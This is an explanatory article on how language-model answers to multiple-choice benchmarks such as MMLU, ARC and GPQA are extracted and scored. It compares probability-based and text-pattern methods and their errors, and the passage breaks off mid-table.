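# Scoring Multiple-Choice Answers from Language Models: Unparseable Responses and Faulty Answer Keys

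## How a multiple-choice answer becomes a score

A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of exam-style questions that researchers use to measure what a language model knows or how well it reasons. The result is usually the percentage of questions the model got right, which people use to compare models and follow progress over the years. Because a language model produces text rather than ticking a box, software has to work out from the text which option the model chose, if any. The score depends on this procedure and on the list of correct answers, as well as on the model.

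Evaluators like multiple-choice questions because free answers are hard to mark automatically. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that the same idea can be worded in many ways, and that the best automatic tools for telling whether two sentences mean the same thing are language models, which are also the systems being tested. A short list of options removes most of this difficulty, but some remains because a model can also word its choice in many ways.

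*Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) introduced ARC, a set of school science questions. One question asks which property of air a barometer measures, and the options are (A) speed, (B) pressure, (C) humidity and (D) temperature. Each option's letter is its *label*. The *key* is the option that the benchmark records as correct, here B. The other three are *distractors*, which the question's author meant to be wrong. The question, its options and its key together make one *item*.

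A *harness* is the software that prompts a model, reads its answers and computes the score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it as the infrastructure that runs an evaluation from end to end. One widely used harness is lm-eval, which Biderman and several of her co-authors develop.

### From prompt to percentage

The harness first turns the item into a prompt by placing the question and the labelled options in a template, which usually adds an instruction about how to answer. Templates differ even for the same benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own model evaluations, compared the templates that several harnesses use for the science benchmark GPQA Diamond. The template in OpenAI's simple-evals includes instructions to think step by step and to put "Answer:" and a letter on the last line. A template in lm-eval ends with "Let's think step by step"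 and prescribes no form for the answer. In the UK government's Inspect harness, the sample prompt for the *GPQA* evaluation requires the entire response to be "ANSWER:" and a letter.

The phrase "step by step" refers to *chain-of-thought prompting*. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, define a chain of thought as a series of intermediate reasoning steps, in ordinary language, that lead to the final answer. They put a few solved examples with written-out reasoning into the prompt, and the model follows the pattern. Asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more, the model writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and that 3 + 6 = 9 before giving 9 as the answer. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, add the sentence "Let's think step by step" instead of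 examples. After the model writes its reasoning, they feed it back to the model followed by "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is", which the model completes.

The model then writes a response, which may be a single letter if there is no chain of thought, but a response with a chain of thought tends to give the choice at the end, after mentioning other options. For example, a response to the barometer item might be: "Wind speed, option A, needs an anemometer, and humidity, option C, needs a hygrometer. A barometer reacts to the weight of the air, so the answer is (B)."

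The harness must extract B from this text. The procedure that maps a model's text to one option or to none is the *extraction rule*. Many rules look for a fixed phrase. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) first searches for "answer is" followed by a letter from A to J, with or without parentheses, which returns B for the response above. In *label-probability scoring*, the harness ignores the text and takes as the answer the label that the model gives the highest probability of being the next token. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) uses this method with prompts that end in "Answer:".

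What remains is to compare the extracted option with the key and to average over all items. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, put the whole procedure into symbols. For item i, let qᵢ be the question, Cᵢ the set of options and aᵢ the key. The model f produces a text tᵢ, the extraction rule s turns the text into an option ĉᵢ, and the accuracy is the share of items on which that option equals the key:

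tᵢ = f(qᵢ, Cᵢ)

ĉᵢ = s(tᵢ)

Acc(f, s) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ĉᵢ = aᵢ]

N is the number of items, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose a harness extracts B, D and A from the first three of four responses and no answer from the fourth, and the keys are B, C, A and D. The items score 1, 0, 1 and 0, so the accuracy is 50%. Accuracy depends on both f and s, so changing the extraction rule can change a model's accuracy even when its responses stay the same.

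The formula gives every item the same weight, but some evaluators compute an accuracy for each subject and then average the subjects. If a model gets 50% on a subject with 100 items and 80% on a subject with 900, the average over items is 77% and the average over subjects is 65%. For MMLU, a benchmark with 57 subjects of unequal size, Biderman and colleagues treat the average over items as the correct one and warn that published reports often do not specify which average they use.

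### Two places where the score can go wrong

The formula compares an extracted option with a key, and either can be wrong. Suppose a model correctly answers B to the barometer question. If the extraction rule returns C, the item scores 0. It also scores 0 if the rule returns B but the answer file mistakenly lists C. The final percentage doesn't show which error occurred. If both occur, the extracted option matches the key and the model gets the point.

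Errors can also add points, so the reported accuracy may be higher than the true accuracy. A model that answers that barometers measure humidity gets a point under the faulty answer file, and a model that chose temperature gets one if the rule returns B by accident.

A wrong key is the same for every model that takes the test, as is a question with several defensible answers or no correct option. An extraction error depends on how a particular model words its responses, so it can lower one model's score a great deal without affecting another's. If the harness has saved the responses, an evaluator can improve the extraction rule and recompute the score in minutes, but correcting a key requires someone who knows the subject.

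### Unparseable, invalid and misread responses

Extraction may fail because of the rule or because of the response. A response is *unparseable* under a given extraction rule if the rule returns no option from it. Another rule may succeed on the same text. A response is *invalid* if a careful human reader finds no single chosen option in it, regardless of the rule. A *misreading* occurs when the rule returns an option that the model did not choose.

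*xFinder* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) formally defines what counts as a single chosen option. The response may give only the option's label, position or content ("B", "the second option", "pressure"), put the option in a stock phrase ("The answer is B"), or turn the question into a statement ("A barometer measures pressure"). If several passages qualify, the one that follows the reasoning counts, or, if there is no reasoning, the response has no valid answer. The paper calls the chosen option the "key answer", a term unrelated to the benchmark's answer key.

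Molfese and colleagues worked from the other end and had human annotators state why a response was invalid. Their instructions list five possible reasons:

- The response contradicts itself, for example by arguing for pressure and concluding "Answer: D".
- The label and the content do not match, as in "Answer: C. pressure".
- The model refuses to answer.
- The response does not engage with the question.
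- The response runs into the length limit before it reaches an answer.

The second reason is open to dispute. A lenient teacher would probably accept "C. pressure" as a slip, since the content is right, but a strict reader can't tell whether the model got the letter or the word wrong. Anyone measuring the quality of an extraction rule against human readers must first decide how to score such answers.

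A response can be valid or invalid, and a rule can return an option or none, so there are four cases. The table shows them for the barometer item, using a rule that returns the first letter after the words "answer is".

| | The rule returns an option | The rule returns none |
|---|---|---|
| Valid response | "It reacts to the weight of the air, so the answer is (B)." The rule returns B. | "It measures pressure." The choice is clear, but the response is unparseable for this rule. |
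| Invalid response | "The answer is B or D." The rule returns B, which is a misreading. | "I would have to see the instrument first." There is no choice to find, and the rule finds none. |

Only the lower right case is not an extraction error, because the rule finds no answer and a reader wouldn't find one either. In the upper right case, the model loses a point because of how it worded its answer. The accuracy formula gives every unparseable response a score of 0, though a harness may instead exclude the item or replace the response with a random option.

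The lower left case is harder to notice because the harness records an ordinary answer. Kojima and colleagues give a real example. The question was what one needs to get in shape, with five options, and the key was B, exercise. The model completed the half-finished sentence with "B, C, and D". Their extraction rule for multiple-choice items takes the first capital letter that fits the answer format, so it returns B, and the response earns a full point despite naming three options.

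Misreadings also occur in the upper left case. "Many people think the answer is D, but a barometer measures pressure" is a valid response, but the rule in the table wrongly returns D. The first-capital-letter rule does worse on whole sentences. Given "A barometer measures pressure", it returns A, which stands for speed. Kojima and colleagues avoid this error because they apply the rule only to the words that complete their half-finished sentence.

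Many evaluations measure the *miss rate*, the share of responses from which the extraction rule returns no option, or (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ĉᵢ = none]. It covers the right-hand column of the table and does not separate valid responses from invalid ones. It also does not count misreadings. A rule that always returns some letter has a miss rate of zero but may still be wrong on many items, so a low miss rate is weak evidence that the extraction works. Someone has to read a sample of the responses to find misreadings.

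### Five benchmarks and their chance levels

Much of the research on scoring uses the same few benchmarks. Hendrycks and colleagues introduced one of them, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). It has 15,908 four-option questions, 14,079 of them in the test set, and covers 57 subjects ranging from elementary mathematics to law. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice material for medical licensing examinations.

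MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU, with 12,032 questions in 14 disciplines and up to ten options per question. Wang and colleagues removed easy and faulty questions from MMLU, added questions from other collections, and had GPT-4 Turbo write extra distractors. Human experts then removed distractors that were correct, so only 83% of the questions have all ten options.

ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, contains 7,787 science questions from school tests for grades 3 to 9, usually with four options but sometimes with three or five. Clark and colleagues put the 2,590 questions that two simple algorithms both answered wrongly into a Challenge Set, and the other 5,197, including the barometer item, into an Easy Set. At least one item, on the circulatory system, has numbered options instead of lettered ones. A rule that looks only for letters finds no answer in "the answer is 4" unless the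 harness has relabelled the options.

*Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues, 2018) introduced OpenBookQA, a set of 5,957 elementary science questions with four options each, 500 of which are in the test set. Each question builds on one of 1,326 facts, such as that metal conducts heat, and the model has to combine that fact with everyday knowledge, such as that a spoon may be made of steel.

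GPQA Diamond is the smallest and most difficult of the five, and Epoch AI (2024) describes its questions as PhD-level. It has 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, drawn from the 448 in the full GPQA set. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), a question qualified only if both expert annotators answered it correctly and most of the skilled non-experts got it wrong. With so few questions, a single misread answer or wrong key can move the score by half a percentage point.

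The *chance level* is the accuracy expected from blind guessing. With k equally likely options it is 1/k, so 25% for four options and 10% for ten. On MMLU-Pro, where questions have 9.47 options on average, it is slightly above 10%. Guessing also raises the score of a model that can solve some of the items. A model that can solve 60% of them and guesses on the rest should score about 70% with four options and 64% with ten.

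A model can still score below chance, however, because a response with no extracted option scores zero. If a model guesses blindly on four-option items and the extraction rule misses a fifth of its responses, its expected score is 20% rather than 25%. When a model scores well below chance on a large benchmark, an evaluator should check the extraction before drawing conclusions about the model.

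## Reading the answer from probabilities or from text

The accuracy formula requires a response to read, but a language model's direct output is a set of probabilities. The model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next after the prompt. Software writes a response by picking a token, adding it to the prompt and repeating. An evaluator can either read the finished response or compare probabilities without generating one, and the two methods often give different answers.

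### Three definitions of the model's answer

In symbols, label-probability scoring picks a label L after a prompt x that contains the question and the labelled options:

answer = argmax_L P(L | x), where L is A, B, C or D

*Option-text scoring* compares the probabilities of the options' full wording instead. In its usual version, called the *cloze* formulation, the prompt contains only the question, and the harness computes how likely the model is to continue with "speed", "pressure" and so on. The probability of an option aᵢ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens aᵢ₁, aᵢ₂, …, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Harnesses add up the logarithms, which gives the same ranking:

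ℓᵢ = Σⱼ log P(aᵢⱼ | x, aᵢ₁, …, aᵢ,ⱼ₋₁)

Each further token lowers this sum, so long options tend to lose to short ones. *Multiple choice normalization*, by EleutherAI, the organisation behind lm-eval, describes several corrections. Dividing ℓᵢ by the number of tokens makes the score depend on how the model splits text, so lm-eval divides by the number of bytes, which for plain English text is the number of characters. lm-eval reports the uncorrected accuracy as "acc" and the corrected one as "acc_norm". Another correction subtracts from ℓᵢ the log-probability that the model gives the option without the question. The difference, called *pointwise mutual information* or PMI, measures how much the question raises the option's probability.

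The accuracy formula uses the remaining definition, in which the model writes a response and its answer is the option stated there.

An invented example shows how much these definitions can differ. A chat model gets the question "What does a barometer measure?" and the options listed in the table. The log-probabilities come from a separate prompt without the options.

| Option | Probability of the label as first token | Log-probability of the text | Log-probability per character | PMI |
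|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. heat | 1.0% | −3.0 | −0.75 | 4.0 |
| B. the pressure of the air | 1.2% | −6.0 | −0.26 | 7.0 |
| C. humidity | 1.5% | −4.0 | −0.50 | 5.5 |
| D. wind speed | 0.3% | −5.0 | −0.50 | 6.0 |

Label-probability scoring returns C, although the four labels together have a probability of only 4%, and most of the remaining probability is on the word "Sure". Option-text scoring returns A without a correction, because "heat" is short and common, and B with either correction. The model's written response is "Sure! A barometer reacts to the weight of the air above it, so the answer is (B)." Whether the model is right therefore depends on how its answer is defined.

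### Why probability scoring never misses

Probability scoring picks the option with the highest of four probabilities, and a harness can break ties by a fixed order. It therefore returns an option for every item, and its miss rate is zero by construction. The evaluator needs no search patterns. Label scoring also takes little compute, since the model only has to process the prompt once.

The same property hides cases in which the model would not have chosen any option. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives an example in which the model's most probable next token is "Zygote". The model is still marked correct, because the correct letter is the most probable of the four.

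### LLaMA's three MMLU scores in 2023

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, wrote that article to explain why its Open LLM Leaderboard gave Meta's LLaMA models much lower MMLU scores in 2023 than Meta's own paper did. Its staff ran three programs for the benchmark and found that each determined a model's answer differently. The original code by MMLU's creators compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. HELM, a harness from Stanford, took the most probable of all tokens as the answer, so a model would be marked wrong if that token was "Zygote". The January 2023 version of lm-eval, which the leaderboard used, compared the probabilities of whole options including their letters, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch".

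| Model | Original code | HELM | lm-eval, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA 65B clearly beat Falcon 40B under the other two programs, but it scored about 15 points lower under lm-eval and fell behind Falcon. GPT-NeoX 20B scored close to chance when it had to pick a letter but well above chance when lm-eval compared whole options, which suggests that it could identify some correct answers but could not match them to their letters.

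The original code and HELM agree closely, probably because every prompt contained five solved examples, after which a model rarely continues with anything but a letter. Prompt wording also differed slightly between the programs, so the definition of the answer may not explain the whole gap. EleutherAI's community then rewrote the MMLU code in lm-eval to match the original, and Hugging Face began to recompute the leaderboard, which it has since archived after evaluating more than 11,000 models.

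### First tokens and written answers in chat models

LLaMA was a *base model*, trained only to continue text. Developers train chat models further to follow instructions and converse, and these models often open with a polite phrase or a refusal. To measure how much this matters, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, gave six chat models MMLU questions without solved examples and told them to "only give a single letter". (They are not the Wang and Ma behind MMLU-Pro.) For each item, they recorded the letter with the highest first-token probability and used a classifier to identify the option chosen in the written response. The mismatch rate is the share of items on which the two differ.

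| Model | Mismatch rate | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

First-token scoring gave every model a lower accuracy than scoring its written answers did, and the gap was largest for the models with the highest mismatch rates. But similar accuracies are poor evidence that first-token scoring finds the answers a model would write. For Mistral 7B v0.1, the two methods disagree on about 15% of items, yet their accuracies differ by less than a percentage point. Both answers are wrong on some of these items, and on others one method's correct answers offset the other's.

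The two methods differed most when a model refused to answer. Llama 2 7B Chat refused every question in MMLU's subject on moral scenarios, so its text contained no answers, while first-token scoring recorded a letter each time. Whether those letters are useful depends on the purpose of the evaluation. They may reveal knowledge that the model's safety training suppresses, but a user would never have seen them.

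Wang and colleagues also tested models on opinion survey questions. Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced mismatches for most of them but did not eliminate the problem. Adding a sample question followed by "Answer: C" did more harm than good. First-token scoring then returned C about 85% of the time for Llama 2 70B Chat, compared with 32% when the model was only told to start with a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly across the options.

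In *Look at the Text*, some of the same researchers (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found an even wider gap for Google's Gemma 7B Instruct, which scored 30.2% on MMLU by first token and 50.8% by written answer. Gemma usually began with "Answer:", so its letter was the third token. When the researchers added typing errors or reordered the options, reading the third token gave slightly more stable results than reading the first, but the written answers still changed least. The exception was Mistral 7B, which nearly always began with a letter and showed almost no difference between the methods.

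*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) proposes a simple fix: begin the model's reply for it with words such as "The answer is", so that a letter is the natural next token. This prevents polite openings, but a model that would have refused now has to name an option.

### Scoring options separately or together

Option-text scoring avoids the problem of letters, but in the cloze formulation the model cannot compare the options. Borchmann (2024), in *In Case You Missed It*, gives the example "Which of these most likely has the greatest mass?" with the option "puppy", which is correct if the other options are a chicken and a lizard but wrong if one of them is a horse. He used GPT-4o to classify the questions and estimated that 21% of ARC's Easy Set and 31% of its Challenge Set can hardly be answered without seeing the other options.

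Borchmann then tested models both ways. When the prompt showed all the options and the harness compared letters, Llama 3.1 70B rose from 64% to 93% on the ARC Challenge Set and from 48% to 89% on OpenBookQA. Qwen 2.5 72B reached 96% on OpenBookQA, above the human score of 92%. Borchmann called the benchmark "essentially solved", although it had seemed to leave a wide gap between models and people.

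Meanwhile, developers had changed methods without announcing it. Borchmann reran the tests and inferred that Meta had scored Llama 2 70B on the ARC Challenge Set with the cloze method (57.4%) and Llama 3 70B with the options visible (92.9%). The reported scores show a gain of more than 35 points. When Borchmann tested both models with the options visible, they scored 79.6% and 91.3%, a gain of about 12 points.

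His comparison changes two things at once: the harness shows the options, and it scores letters instead of text. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, tested an intermediate method that separates the two changes. In this *hybrid* scoring, the prompt shows the labelled options, but the harness compares the probabilities of their full texts, corrected for length. On the ARC Challenge Set, Yi 34B got 61.5% with cloze scoring, 83.0% with hybrid scoring and 90.7% with label scoring, so most of its gain came from seeing the options. Mistral 7B got 53.6%, 52.6% and 74.8%, so its gain came only when the harness also compared letters. Microsoft's phi-2 showed a similar pattern, with 54.1%, 58.4% and 76.8%. For these smaller models, being unable to compare the options explains little of the low cloze score. A prompt with lettered options probably leads a model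 to expect a letter next, which makes the full text of any option an unnatural continuation.

Alzahrani and colleagues were mainly concerned with the effect on rankings. They ranked 11 models on MMLU by label scoring, then varied the scoring method, the order of the options and the symbols in front of them. Some models moved by up to eight places. Replacing label scoring with cloze scoring reversed the order of 13 of the 55 pairs of models. Yi 6B dropped from third to eighth place and phi-2 from sixth to tenth. With hybrid scoring, 8 pairs changed order.

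The study also showed that label scoring is vulnerable to models' preferences for certain letters or positions. Llama 2 7B scored 41.8% on the original MMLU, 66.4% when the researchers moved every correct answer to position A, and 23.4%, below chance, when they moved every correct answer to D. Cloze scoring almost removes this preference because the model sees neither letters nor positions. Alzahrani and colleagues recommend hybrid scoring as a compromise, but it lowered Mistral 7B's MMLU score from 59.6% to 42.9%, which makes it a poor choice for measuring what a model can do.

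Few people now use the models tested in 2023 and 2024. But evaluators still have to choose how to define a model's answer, and the choice matters more now that some models reason at length.

### Models that reason before they answer

Label scoring compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D before the model has written anything. If a model needs three steps of arithmetic to find the answer, it has not taken any of them yet. Its next token would be the start of the reasoning, so the letter probabilities reflect at best what it would have guessed. Cloze scoring has the same defect because it also measures continuations of the bare question.

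Researchers can force a reasoning model to answer immediately. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025), which studies how to recognise boilerplate replies from their first token, inserts an empty thinking phase into the prompt so that the next token belongs to the reply. On a benchmark, this would measure the model's performance without reasoning.

The alternative is to let the model reason and compare the labels' probabilities afterwards. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) interrupts the reasoning at each step, forces an answer and records the most probable option. This gives a series of answers A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, in which the model may switch from one option to another. The most probable label therefore depends on the point at which the evaluator reads it. Reading it at the end makes sense, but the harness then has to generate the whole response, so label scoring no longer takes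 little compute. Label scoring also returns an option even when the reasoning hits the length limit before reaching an answer.

The method cannot be used with many commercial models. Biderman and colleagues point out that these models' interfaces often do not reveal log-probabilities, so outside evaluators have to use written answers. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark on the morals of fables, got the probabilities of GPT-4o's 20 most likely tokens through OpenAI's interface, and these nearly always included the labels. It could not get probabilities for Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 or the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1.

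### Which definition evaluators use in 2025 and 2026

Evaluators still use probabilities for base models, especially during training. A base model may not follow the instruction to choose an option, so its text can be impossible to interpret, but its probabilities still show whether it favours the correct option. The main disagreement is over whether to score the option labels or the option texts, which is called cloze scoring. In *OLMES*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tracked a 7-billion-parameter model through training. Its MMLU score with labels stayed at chance until it had seen about 400 billion tokens, while cloze scoring showed progress much earlier. The label score later overtook the cloze score. Llama 3 70B, a strong model, got 93.7% on the ARC Challenge Set with labels and 69.0% with cloze scoring.

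Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with a different test in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* They looked for methods whose scores rise steadily during training, are clearly above chance and rank models consistently. They compared pairs of set-ups that differed in only one choice. With 13 Finnish and Norwegian models of 2 billion parameters, cloze scoring won 76% of its comparisons and label scoring won 20%. With three larger models, the figures were 61% and 38%, which the researchers treat as suggestive because there were so few models.

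Gu and colleagues therefore recommend computing both scores and keeping the better one. *OPEN-1B* (2026) largely follows this rule for a small model with a fully documented training run, but reports a separate MMLU score using labels only. The comparison model, OLMo 2 1B, gets 26.9% on that score, barely above chance, so the result is little evidence of what the model knows. Keeping the better score also inflates results through luck. A model that guesses independently under both methods on OpenBookQA's 500 test items should score about one point above chance.

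Cloze scoring also leaves the evaluator to choose a correction. *Surface Form Competition* gives one reason the raw probability can mislead. "Computer" and "PC" may express the same answer, but if only "computer" is among the options, it loses the probability that the model gives to "PC". The paper proposes a form of PMI as the remedy. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues question how much this competition explains, and their main finding is the title of their paper, *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*. Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, shows that dividing by length often overcorrects and favours long options, and proposes a score with an explicit assumption about how long answers tend to be. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) avoids the issue by giving all options the same length in tokens, which only someone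 who writes the questions can do.

Evaluators usually score chat and reasoning models on their written answers, as in the GPQA Diamond templates of simple-evals and Inspect. Some projects use both probabilities and written answers. *HEAD-QA v2* (2025), a benchmark of healthcare exam questions, compares average log-probabilities per token with methods based on written answers, and *Olmo 3* (2025) reports separate multiple-choice and generated-answer results for base models.

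The written answer is the most reasonable one to count as the model's answer, because it is what a user receives and it comes after any reasoning. Scoring it also lets evaluators run the same test on open and closed models. In practice, though, the harness has to find the chosen option in free text, and it can find none or return the wrong one.

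## Finding the chosen option with text patterns

Most harnesses search written answers with *regular expressions*, short formulas that describe a sequence of characters. Unlike a search for exact text, a regular expression can find "Answer: A", "answer:B" and many similar variants, and return just the letter. The technique is old, but Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, which describes how the company tests current models, lists it as the scoring method for the multiple-choice benchmarks Global-MMLU-Lite and MMMU Pro.

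### How a pattern works

*eval_multi_choice*, a 16-line scoring program, relies on a single pattern:

`Final Answer:\s*([A-F])`

In the pattern `Final Answer:\s*([A-F])`, ordinary characters match themselves, so the text must contain "Final Answer:". The code `\s*` matches any number of spaces or line breaks, including none. `[A-F]` matches one letter from A to F, and the parentheses around it mark the part that the program returns. The program returns B from "A barometer reacts to the weight of the air. Final Answer: B". It finds no match in "The answer is B" and stops with an error.

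MMLU-Pro's first pattern covers that wording:

`answer is \(?([A-J])\)?`

A backslash makes the parenthesis after it ordinary text, and a question mark makes the preceding character optional, so the pattern matches both "answer is B" and "answer is (B)". The letter range has to cover all of the benchmark's options, since a pattern with `[A-D]` cannot return the last six of ten options.

A pattern matches characters without regard to meaning. MMLU-Pro's pattern doesn't require the letter to stand alone, so it returns A from "The answer is Air pressure", even though option A in the barometer item is speed. Adding `\b`, the code for the edge of a word, after the letter would prevent this.

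### From a strict pattern to a last resort

Few patterns cover every wording, so many evaluators arrange several in a *cascade*. The software tries the strictest pattern first and moves to the next only if it finds nothing. The published code of MMLU-Pro works in this order:

1. It looks for "answer is" followed by a letter from A to J, and takes the first match.
2. If there is none, it looks for "Answer:" or "answer:" followed by a letter.
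3. If that also fails, it takes the last capital from A to J that stands alone anywhere in the response.
4. If there is no such letter, it returns nothing, and the scoring program picks an option at random.

The first step is to search the response for the phrase "The answer is (X)". Wang and colleagues, who built MMLU-Pro, give most models five solved examples that end in this phrase before the question.

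OpenAI's simple-evals has no such last resort for GPQA, so a response scores zero if it lacks the line that the prompt requests, such as "Answer: B". The pattern for that line ignores capitalisation and allows a dollar sign before the letter, probably because the placeholder in the prompt is "$LETTER" and some models copy the sign. A similar pattern for translated tests in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.evals.answer_parsing* (2025) also accepts Arabic and Bengali letters.

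According to the *Filters* documentation page for lm-evaluation-harness (lm-eval), an evaluator can define several extraction procedures for the same responses, and each produces its own row in the results table. Several tasks have a row called "strict-match" and another called "flexible-extract". Readers can compare the rows to see how much the score depends on the extraction rule, but anyone who quotes a single score has to choose one row.

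A pattern like the one in the strict row can miss clearly stated answers. In a proposed correction to lm-eval, *fixed mmlu generative response extraction* (2024), the developer RawthiL reported that the pattern for written MMLU answers gave many models an accuracy of zero. It missed answers such as "Correct answer is (B)" and a plain "(B)". Blind guessing would have scored about 25% if the harness had been able to extract the guesses.

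### One response, several verdicts

An invented medical question shows how the rules differ. It asks for the most likely cause of jaundice in a traveller who ate raw shellfish a month earlier. The options are (A) influenza virus, (B) measles virus, (C) hepatitis B virus and (D) hepatitis A virus. All four responses in the table choose D, so a rule that extracts any other letter is wrong.

| Response | "Answer: X" | First "answer is X" | Last letter in parentheses | Last standalone capital | MMLU-Pro's cascade |
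|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer is (D), since this is not hepatitis B." | none | D | D | B | D |
| "It must be (D). Unlike hepatitis B, it spreads through food." | none | none | D | B | B |
| "Many would say the answer is (C), but shellfish carry the hepatitis A virus. Answer: D" | D | C | C | D | C |
| "Most likely the hepatitis A virus." | none | none | none | A | A |

The strictest rule, which accepts only "Answer: X", misses three responses and misreads none. The loosest, which takes the last standalone capital, misses none and misreads three. In the first row, it takes the B in "hepatitis B" as the chosen option and scores the response as measles. MMLU-Pro's cascade also misreads three. These responses are deliberately difficult, and the cascade would do much better on ordinary ones, but they show that adding steps can turn many missed answers into misreadings instead of correct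 readings.

The first response also gets different scores in the two lm-eval rows. The strict pattern extracts everything after "The answer is" up to the final full stop, which gives "(D), since this is not hepatitis B". That text doesn't match the key, so the item scores 0. The flexible pattern extracts only "(D)", so the item scores 1.

A last-resort pattern may extract an answer even from a refusal. MMLU-Pro's third step looks for the last standalone capital letter from A to J. If a model responds to a ten-option question with "I would need to see the blood results first", that letter is the word "I", so the step records the ninth option, I, as the model's choice.

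Patterns can also fail in ways that their authors probably didn't foresee. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) lists five patterns that are tried in order. The last one looks for "answer" or "correct", then spaces or a colon, then any letter. Given "The correct choice is (B)", it returns C, the first letter of "choice". Such errors probably had little effect in that study, because a language model also reads every response and the pattern's result is used only if the model returns no answer.

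### The first match or the last

A response may contain a pattern more than once, especially if the model revises its answer. In "The answer is (A). Wait, a barometer measures pressure, so the answer is (B)", the last match is the chosen option. But the last match can be wrong if the model adds a comment after its answer, as in "The answer is (B). Anyone who thought the answer is (D) had a thermometer in mind."

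Evaluators differ on which match to use when a response contains several. MMLU-Pro's first pattern takes the first match, while *ABCD* (2026), a study of biases in multiple-choice tests, adapts the same pattern to take the last. Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, use both rules. They take the last letter after a Japanese word for "answer", then fall back to a standalone letter at the end of the text, and then to the first standalone letter anywhere. The last fallback is probably safer in Japanese than in English, where "A" and "I" are also words.

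*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) first looks for an explicit phrase such as "Option C is correct". If there is none, it accepts the first isolated letter in the final sentence, and if that sentence has no isolated letter, it marks the response as incorrect. This rule ignores letters in the reasoning, but it would still count a closing remark about hepatitis B as a choice of B.

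### Misses and misreadings in the score

If a harness gives unparseable responses zero points, adding a looser step at the end of the cascade can raise a model's accuracy but never lower it, because the step acts only on responses that would have scored zero anyway, even if it misreads some of them. If the strict steps miss 100 of 1,000 four-option items and the new step returns letters at random, the model gains about 25 correct answers, or 2.5 percentage points. A higher score after such a change is therefore no evidence that answers are being extracted more accurately.

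Replacing a strict rule with a loose one can introduce errors, because the loose rule also acts on responses that the strict one read correctly. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe such a case in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, their work on models that reason in Greek. One of their scorers took the last option mentioned as the answer, which distorted a result by 29.8 percentage points. They now read the answer line that the prompt requests, search the rest of the text only if that line is missing, and report how often that happens.

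Reporting the share of responses that lack the requested line is useful because it can vary a great deal even between nearly identical models. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one model three times, changing only the random seed, which affects the starting values and the order of the training data. The line was missing from 10%, 41% and 3% of responses. The run with 41% also had the lowest accuracy, 68.7% compared with about 76% for the others. Its result on logic questions had collapsed too, so the accuracy gap may reflect both weaker reasoning and poorer formatting. Accuracy alone would not have shown the formatting problem.

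Miss rates also differ between model families. *ABCD* reports that its first pattern found an answer in more than 95% of most models' MMLU-Pro outputs, but in only about 70% to 80% of outputs from two DeepSeek models. An evaluator who stopped after that pattern would have marked about 20% to 30% of the DeepSeek responses wrong, whatever answer they gave. Later patterns in the cascade recover many of these answers, but they are also more likely to extract an option the model didn't choose.

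The choice of extraction rule can affect scores more than most differences between models do. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the same set of outputs scored between 54.59% and 90.37% under three extraction rules. The paper treats the rule as part of the benchmark's definition and advises evaluators to publish the exact rule, test it on labelled examples and use it for every model. Using the same rule makes a comparison reproducible, but the comparison is still unfair if the rule suits one model's wording better than another's.

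### Checking patterns against human readers

Measuring how often a rule is right requires knowing which option each response chose. For their xFinder study, released in 2024 and published in 2025, Yu and colleagues used test data in which people had checked these choices. They compared the checked answers with those extracted by the patterns in three harnesses and by xFinder, a small language model they had trained to extract answers. *Extraction accuracy* is the share of responses for which the extracted answer matches the human-checked one.

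The results below are for questions with lettered options and prompts that did not restrict the form of the answer.

| Extraction method | Extraction accuracy |
|---|---|
| OpenCompass | 77.5% |
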